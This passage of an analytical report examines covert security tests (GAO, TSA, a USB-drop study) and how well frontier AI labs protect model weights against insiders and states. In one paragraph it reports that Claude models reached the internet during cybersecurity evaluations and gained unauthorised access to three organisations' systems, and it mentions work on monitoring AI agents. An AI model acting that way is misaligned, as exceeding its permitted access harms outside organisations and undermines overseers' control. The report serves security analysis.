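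The 64 per cent figure can be too high or too low. If a 5 per cent success rate means that one building in 20 has a side door that never locks, an adversary who tries the same building 20 times still has only a 5 per cent chance. But an adversary who learns from each failure and changes the pretext will have a better than 64 per cent chance.

Detection at successive stages may also depend on a shared cause. Suppose the lab is so short of staff on half the days that nobody detects anything, while on the other days each stage has a 60 per cent chance of detection. The average is still 30 per cent per stage, but 51 per cent of intrusions go undetected instead of 24 per cent. A lab that runs exercises only on quiet, fully staffed days would not discover this.

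### Covert tests of federal buildings

GAO ran 27 covert tests at 14 federal buildings guarded by the Federal Protective Service. Its investigators carried a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests. Even if these tests had been a random sample, there were so few that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to about 70 per cent. GAO chose the buildings for variety, so its result strictly applies only to them. However, guards also missed about half the items in the service's own 488 usable tests from 2020 to 2023.

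In an older set of the service's tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found items in 18 of 53 attempts (34 per cent). The later figure looks better, but the two sets of tests may not have been equally difficult, because the service has used a standard test kit in all its regions only since 2022.

Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors between 2020 and 2023. This figure alone doesn't show what share they caught, because nobody counted the items they missed. If they caught half, as in the tests, a similar number entered the buildings. Likewise, an AI lab that counts only the suspicious visitors it turned away can't tell what share it stopped.

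The newest results, from GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), are worse. Investigators tested 30 medical facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) by carrying a multi-tool with an illegally long blade in a backpack, and staff did not detect it at any of them. But 28 of the facilities had no metal detector, which VA policy doesn't require, so those results mainly reflect a decision not to search visitors. At another facility, the detector was not in use. At the last one, the detector sounded an alarm, but nobody questioned the investigator.

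In 25 of 26 further tests, nobody confronted an investigator who sat in a waiting room for five minutes, apparently drinking vodka. Police or guards were nearby in eight tests but did not notice or act. In nine others, the investigators saw no security staff. A lab would use training or clearer rules if guards failed to notice or act, and more guards or a different patrol route if none were around.

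The tests closest to espionage involved rooms closed to the public. Investigators got into such rooms, including offices and a laboratory for drawing blood, at eight of 16 facilities. Locked doors stopped them at five. At two, staff questioned them only after they were inside. The investigators had no fixed plan and tried doors when they saw an opportunity, so eight of 16 is a poor estimate for the whole department. Hospitals, unlike AI labs, also admit the public. Still, locks seem to have kept investigators out more often than staff did.

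According to GAO, some of these weaknesses were related to vulnerabilities that the VA had already identified in its own risk assessments. The VA had not recorded a decision on more than 80 per cent of the recommendations in those assessments. A VA spokesman said the department was working to raise police pay and had brought its police under one office, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026).

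### Covert tests of airport screening

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has tested airport screening for two decades. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight such audits since 2004. After tests at eight airports in 2015, he said his team had found "layers of security simply missing", and attributed the failures to technology, human error and TSA's procedures (The Washington Times (2015)). Roth told senators that the government had classified the results, so there is no official failure rate. DHS OIG (2017) again found weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures, and also withheld the numbers.

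These older audits are of little use for estimating how well screening works today. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) is more useful to an AI lab because it examines how the tests went wrong. TSA had teams from headquarters and teams of local airport staff run the same scenarios. GAO compared their results in about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. The local teams consistently recorded higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results.

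GAO's observations suggest why. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests, which could alert the screeners. At another, a screener said that staff often knew a test was happening because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also made their own test items from partly different materials, so some items were probably easier to find than others.

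A separate TSA office had a better method. It selected airports at random and told the local security director only just before a test. It then tested several checkpoints at once and left, because it could not reliably stop news of the test from spreading. It also decided in advance which results to exclude, such as those from screeners who had already faced the same item. An AI lab with several offices could copy most of this, though it would have far fewer tests to analyse.

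Secrecy can make a good test useless. In July 2025, TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and later that year the inspector general's testers found that its scanners could not effectively screen shoes. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. TSA therefore could not properly discuss the problem it was supposed to fix. By April 2026, about seven months after the warning, the agency had taken no corrective action, according to a senator's letter described in WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). A lab that restricts its exercise reports has to give access to the people who will fix the problems.

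### The University of Illinois USB trial

Attackers sometimes leave USB drives where employees will find them, hoping that someone will plug one in. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested this tactic by dropping 297 drives around the University of Illinois in April 2015. The files on the drives contained a link to an image on the researchers' server, which recorded when somebody opened a file while online. The drives ran no code automatically.

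People opened files on 135 drives, or 45 per cent. The first person did so within six minutes, and the median time was 6.9 hours, so a security team that took a day to react would have been too late in most cases. Passers-by had removed 290 drives, or 98 per cent, by the end of the trial. Some may have plugged in a drive without opening a file, so Tischer and colleagues estimate a success rate of 45 to 98 per cent. But they also report that people returned 36 drives without ever connecting them, which lowers the maximum to about 86 per cent.

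Labels such as "confidential" made little difference. The rate was 50 per cent for those drives and 45 per cent for unlabelled ones. It was 29 per cent for drives with a return address, perhaps because finders could contact the owner. Chance could also explain that gap. In a survey of 62 people who had opened files, 68 per cent said they wanted to return the drive, but some may have overstated that motive to look honest.

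The trial also shows how news of a test spreads. On the second day, a student posted a photograph of one drive on Facebook, and two hours later someone asked about the drives on Reddit. There is no clear sign that these warnings helped. People opened files on 51 per cent of the drives dropped on Monday and 39 per cent of those dropped on Tuesday, but Tuesday's drives included all those with return addresses. Without them, Tuesday's rate was 47 per cent.

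The trial is more than ten years old, and most of the survey's respondents were students. An earlier study of 200 drives left in public places in four cities, which Tischer and colleagues cite, found a rate of only 17 per cent. A lab can't assume that either figure applies to its own staff. It also needs to measure which computers people use, because a researcher who opens a found drive on an old laptop at home does less harm than one who connects it to a work computer. If the lab's computers refuse unknown drives, the most useful result may be how many people hand the drive to security.

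### What a simulation leaves out

A lab that stops a small red team has not shown that it could stop an OC4 state operation, which has far more people and time. Defenders sometimes object, however, that testers are unrealistically strong. John Pistole, then head of TSA, told a House hearing in 2013 that its testers knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage (Good Morning America). His objection is reasonable for outsiders, but an insider may know the procedures just as well, and some tactics, such as drinking from a vodka bottle in a waiting room, require no special knowledge. A lab can reduce the disagreement by recording what it told the testers and which steps depended on that information.

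If staff find out about an exercise in advance, a good result proves little, but a bad one is still worth taking seriously because they failed despite the warning. Employees who think any visitor could be a tester may check more badges, but their suspicion is useful only if they learn to look for the right things. The TSA screeners who recognised the test bag, for example, had learned to spot a bag that no terrorist would carry.

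Exercises cannot simulate real disloyalty or coercion. A volunteer who plays a thief knows that she will not go to prison and that nobody is threatening her family. Her behaviour does not show how many colleagues would accept a bribe, or whether a frightened employee would ask for help. It is also poor evidence about whether colleagues would notice a real thief's anxiety. Exercises are more useful for testing the many defences that work the same way whatever the motive. For example, a log records the same download whether an engineer is stealing for money or taking part in a test, so the result is good evidence about the log.

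Companies also choose what to test, and may avoid the places where they expect to do badly. They can choose poorly even without that motive. GAO found that the TSA office responsible for the local tests chose scenarios largely by professional judgement and did not use the agency's formal risk assessments. Officials replied that they wanted to cover the whole range of screening procedures. This is reasonable for checking whether staff follow the rules, but it shows less about defences against the most likely attacks. A lab can fairly argue that law and safety require some exclusions and that outsiders don't know where its secrets are, but an outside test manager could still review the list of exclusions.

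### Published results from AI labs

A limited search found no published results from a physical or personnel security test at an AI lab, either from the lab or from an outside assessor. Labs may well run such tests privately. The closest publications concern the behaviour of AI systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), for example, describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company encouraged other labs to review their own evaluations in the same way. METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI tested software that monitors AI agents. Neither publication shows whether a stranger could get into a lab's offices and see confidential work.

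Labs have a good reason to keep the details private, since a report on an unrepaired weakness would help a spy. But they could publish totals without describing any method. GAO did something similar with its federal building tests, removing sensitive details and releasing a public version about six weeks after the restricted one. A lab could wait until it had retested its repairs, then publish the number of attempts, how many succeeded, how quickly staff reported them and how many repairs worked.

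A lab would also have to commit to publishing the results before it knew them. Otherwise, a lab that runs five independent exercises, with a 50 per cent chance of passing each, has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least one and could publish only that one.

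## How well frontier labs are protected now

Labs publish no results from tests of their offices or staff, so outsiders must judge their protection from the labs' written commitments and from estimates by people who know some of their defences. Neither gives much reason to think a lab could keep out a determined state.

### What the companies promise

The five best-known American developers have all published frameworks that tie stronger models to stronger security. This section compares Anthropic's framework (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

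| Company | Security it promises or recommends | What this means for insiders and states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep or improve its existing protections; recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds | Has not promised by itself to stop states |
| OpenAI | Extra controls at "High" capability, and more at "Critical", even during development | Limits staff access to what each job needs; names no RAND level |
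| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that speed up AI research, SL4 for those that automate it | Covers ordinary state operations only at the top step |
| Meta | For the riskiest models, access for a few experts, and protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Names no adversary |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models | Leaves states out of the target |

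Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to check because RAND has published what each one involves. But RAND's SL2 covers only outside opportunists, so a model that could help someone build a weapon might have little protection against the company's own staff. Meta's wording is the hardest to check because nobody outside the company can say what is commercially practicable.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, criticises OpenAI's framework for giving little detail about which additional measures would apply to its most dangerous models, or when. It recommends stronger security for models that a company uses only internally, including versions without refusals and versions trained to misbehave for research. A thief would often prefer these models to the public product, and they may never go through the tests that trigger stricter protection.

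Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) described a widening gap between companies and blamed it on the lack of a common regulatory minimum.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's existing protections follow its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied to a model on 22 May 2025. It had narrowed the standard eight days earlier. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026), but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

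A "sophisticated" insider was anyone inside the company who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The definition depended on access rather than skill, so an engineer with no knowledge of espionage would count if their job allowed them to request access. The exclusion therefore covered the people best placed to copy the weights.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included an insider threat programme, fake model weights as bait for intruders, searches for listening devices, and red-team exercises on physical security. In its May 2025 report on the standard, it listed limits on outgoing data and a system that requires two people's authorisation. Both make theft harder for an employee with access, but Anthropic no longer promised that these measures would be enough to prevent it.

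The critical forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* concerned insiders at the companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of those companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, at about 6 per cent within a year, but pointed out that Anthropic's promise made no exception for its suppliers.

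An Anthropic employee replied that people with access to those machines counted as sophisticated insiders, so the policy already excluded them. The employee added that the standard was mainly meant to stop individuals and small terrorist groups from getting help with weapons, and that theft by a cloud company would add little to that risk. The critic answered that nearly everyone takes "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 readers had assumed. The employee did not accept that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, but agreed to argue for clearer wording.

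The reply is persuasive about the danger, since a large cloud company is unlikely to pass a stolen model to terrorists. It is less persuasive about the promise, because a company that lists corporate spies among the attackers it can stop should say so if it excludes those who work for its suppliers.

### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

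For models at that level, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer have security roughly in line with SL4. It also recommends that developers make a strong case that even a malicious insider with maximum access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. These recommendations are much stricter than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

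Anthropic's plan includes research projects on unusually strong security and a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers stop to improve their defences while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticises the change because it abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable (Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

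Anthropic's argument applies only partly to theft. A lab that protects its weights keeps that model from thieves, whatever its rivals do. But a terrorist group that would accept any sufficiently capable model can target the lab with the weakest defences, even if every other lab is secure.

### Estimates from outside

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. It gave no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

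Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against states using advanced methods, and said it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

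Earlier estimates were lower or similar. In June 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose research had US government backing, described some leading labs' defences against espionage as pitiful, in the words of The Washington Times (2024). In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the draft *SL5 Standard*, put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and on their way to a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She stressed that this was her own estimate and that some labs seemed much further behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

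At face value, these figures suggest that the best labs improved by less than one level in the 18 months after Thiergart's talk. They are too rough to prove it, because different people judged different groups of companies and none explained how they reached their figures. The figures could also share a source, because the few outsiders who have seen the labs' defences know one another.

A single number can also hide uneven defences, because a lab can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that by February 2026 Anthropic allowed only approved software to run on its systems, a measure RAND expects at SL4. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but it did so through the network, while SL4 requires limits in the hardware.

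A lab rated just below SL3 may be well defended against hackers and still lack some of the controls meant for its own staff. The ratings also concern model weights, so they do not show whether a lab could find a recorder in a conference room or protect a training method that 40 people know.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have been publicly confirmed since. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access, and neither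 model was as capable as the best of its time.

People have gained unauthorized access to labs' systems and models without taking weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was then among Anthropic's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and that nobody took weights or customer data.

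Anthropic responded quickly, but it learned of the incident through an outside tip. The contractors didn't need the weights, because anyone who can use a model without its safeguards has much of what a thief wants until the company cuts off access.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims may not notice that their weights were copied, and those that do may keep quiet. If states had stolen weights three times, and each theft had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all three remained secret would be about 51 per cent (0.8^3).

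### Whether labs should try to stop superpowers

If leading labs are near SL3, they have to decide how much further to go. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner, wants American labs to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider protecting models from a superpower implausible and warn that trying would drive away talent. They would direct security mainly at terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

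Thiergart bases her case on sabotage as well as theft. She argues that close competition increases the incentive to sabotage, in response to the claim that American labs have little to protect once China has equally good models. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a lab set back by weeks might never catch up. A hidden attack that slowly degraded a lab's models could do similar damage. Other states with strong cyber forces would still have reasons to attack.

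The Task Force is asking labs to prepare for SL5, but not to operate at it yet. Its draft standard concentrates on work that takes years, such as building data centres and ordering hardware. As an invented example, suppose extra protection costs $500 million if it is built into a new data centre and $3 billion if it is added later. Building it in is cheaper on average if the lab thinks the chance of needing it is more than one in six.

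Thiergart accepts much of the objection about talent. She says that labs cannot work with only US citizens, that government clearances are too slow, and that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She therefore wants new arrangements for AI companies, but nobody has shown that these would stop a superpower. She also leaves open whether a lab could keep serving customers at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that this level of security was not yet possible.

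A good argument for the opposing view is that states and terrorists respond differently to threats. No company can be confident of stopping a top-priority operation by a superpower, but other states can threaten to retaliate against the superpower's own cities, companies and computer systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on such deterrence, and expect rival powers to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country overwhelming dominance. A terrorist group has much less to lose, so labs have to keep it out. An employee who believes that everyone should have the model may not care about punishment either.

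Secrecy could increase the danger between states, because a rival government that cannot find out what a lab is building may assume the worst and attack. Deterrence works less well against theft because the victim has to notice the loss and identify the thief before anyone can retaliate.

Both sides of this disagreement want defences against terrorists and hostile employees, which labs have not finished building. SL4 is a useful intermediate target. A superpower could still defeat a lab at this level, but it can run only a few top-priority operations, so it would probably have to give up another important target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends about this level of protection for the riskiest internal models, and Anthropic recommends it for the industry at its higher thresholds.

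A lab could therefore finish SL3 and work towards SL4 without settling the dispute. But it cannot postpone the question when it designs new buildings, because the design may rule out SL5 later.

### What governments could add

Rosen thinks the labs need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government. A warning that a foreign intelligence service is approaching researchers at conferences, for example, would let a lab brief the right team before anyone responds. Labs can't get this information by spending more on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, puts more responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

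Governments could also test the labs' security. CyberScoop reports that American and British government researchers have had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, safety filters and training data, but they studied how well the models resist attack and misuse, not who could enter the offices. Thiergart proposes that US intelligence agencies run red-team exercises against the labs. The agencies could imitate a foreign intelligence service far more realistically than a private testing firm. But they would also learn exactly how to break into the lab, which may worry a company that is in dispute with its own government or has customers abroad.

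Thiergart proposes supporting companies that reach a certain security level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Without a reliable way to measure that level, companies would have a reason to overstate it.

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important priority. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth and audit methods seventh. In a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, standards for top-tier red-team exercises came second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such exercises and audits to AI labs. They disclose this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the recommendations.

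### Which rules reach people and buildings

EU law goes furthest. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. It calls for measures against insider threats, including background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, as well as outside security reviews and tests of physical and network defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The code mainly protects weights, so a company could follow it closely and still leave its training methods exposed.

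California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes employees. The law does not require an independent audit of this protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a spy who copied a model and took it home.

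The White House document of September 2026 contains a pledge of outside evaluation, but the pledge alone does not establish whether the evaluator would examine hiring, visitor control or meeting rooms.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its regular risk reports, which cover security controls. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick friendly ones. But a reviewer who reads a report learns mainly what the company has written about its defences. To find out whether a stranger could reach the research floor, the reviewer would need permission to have someone try.
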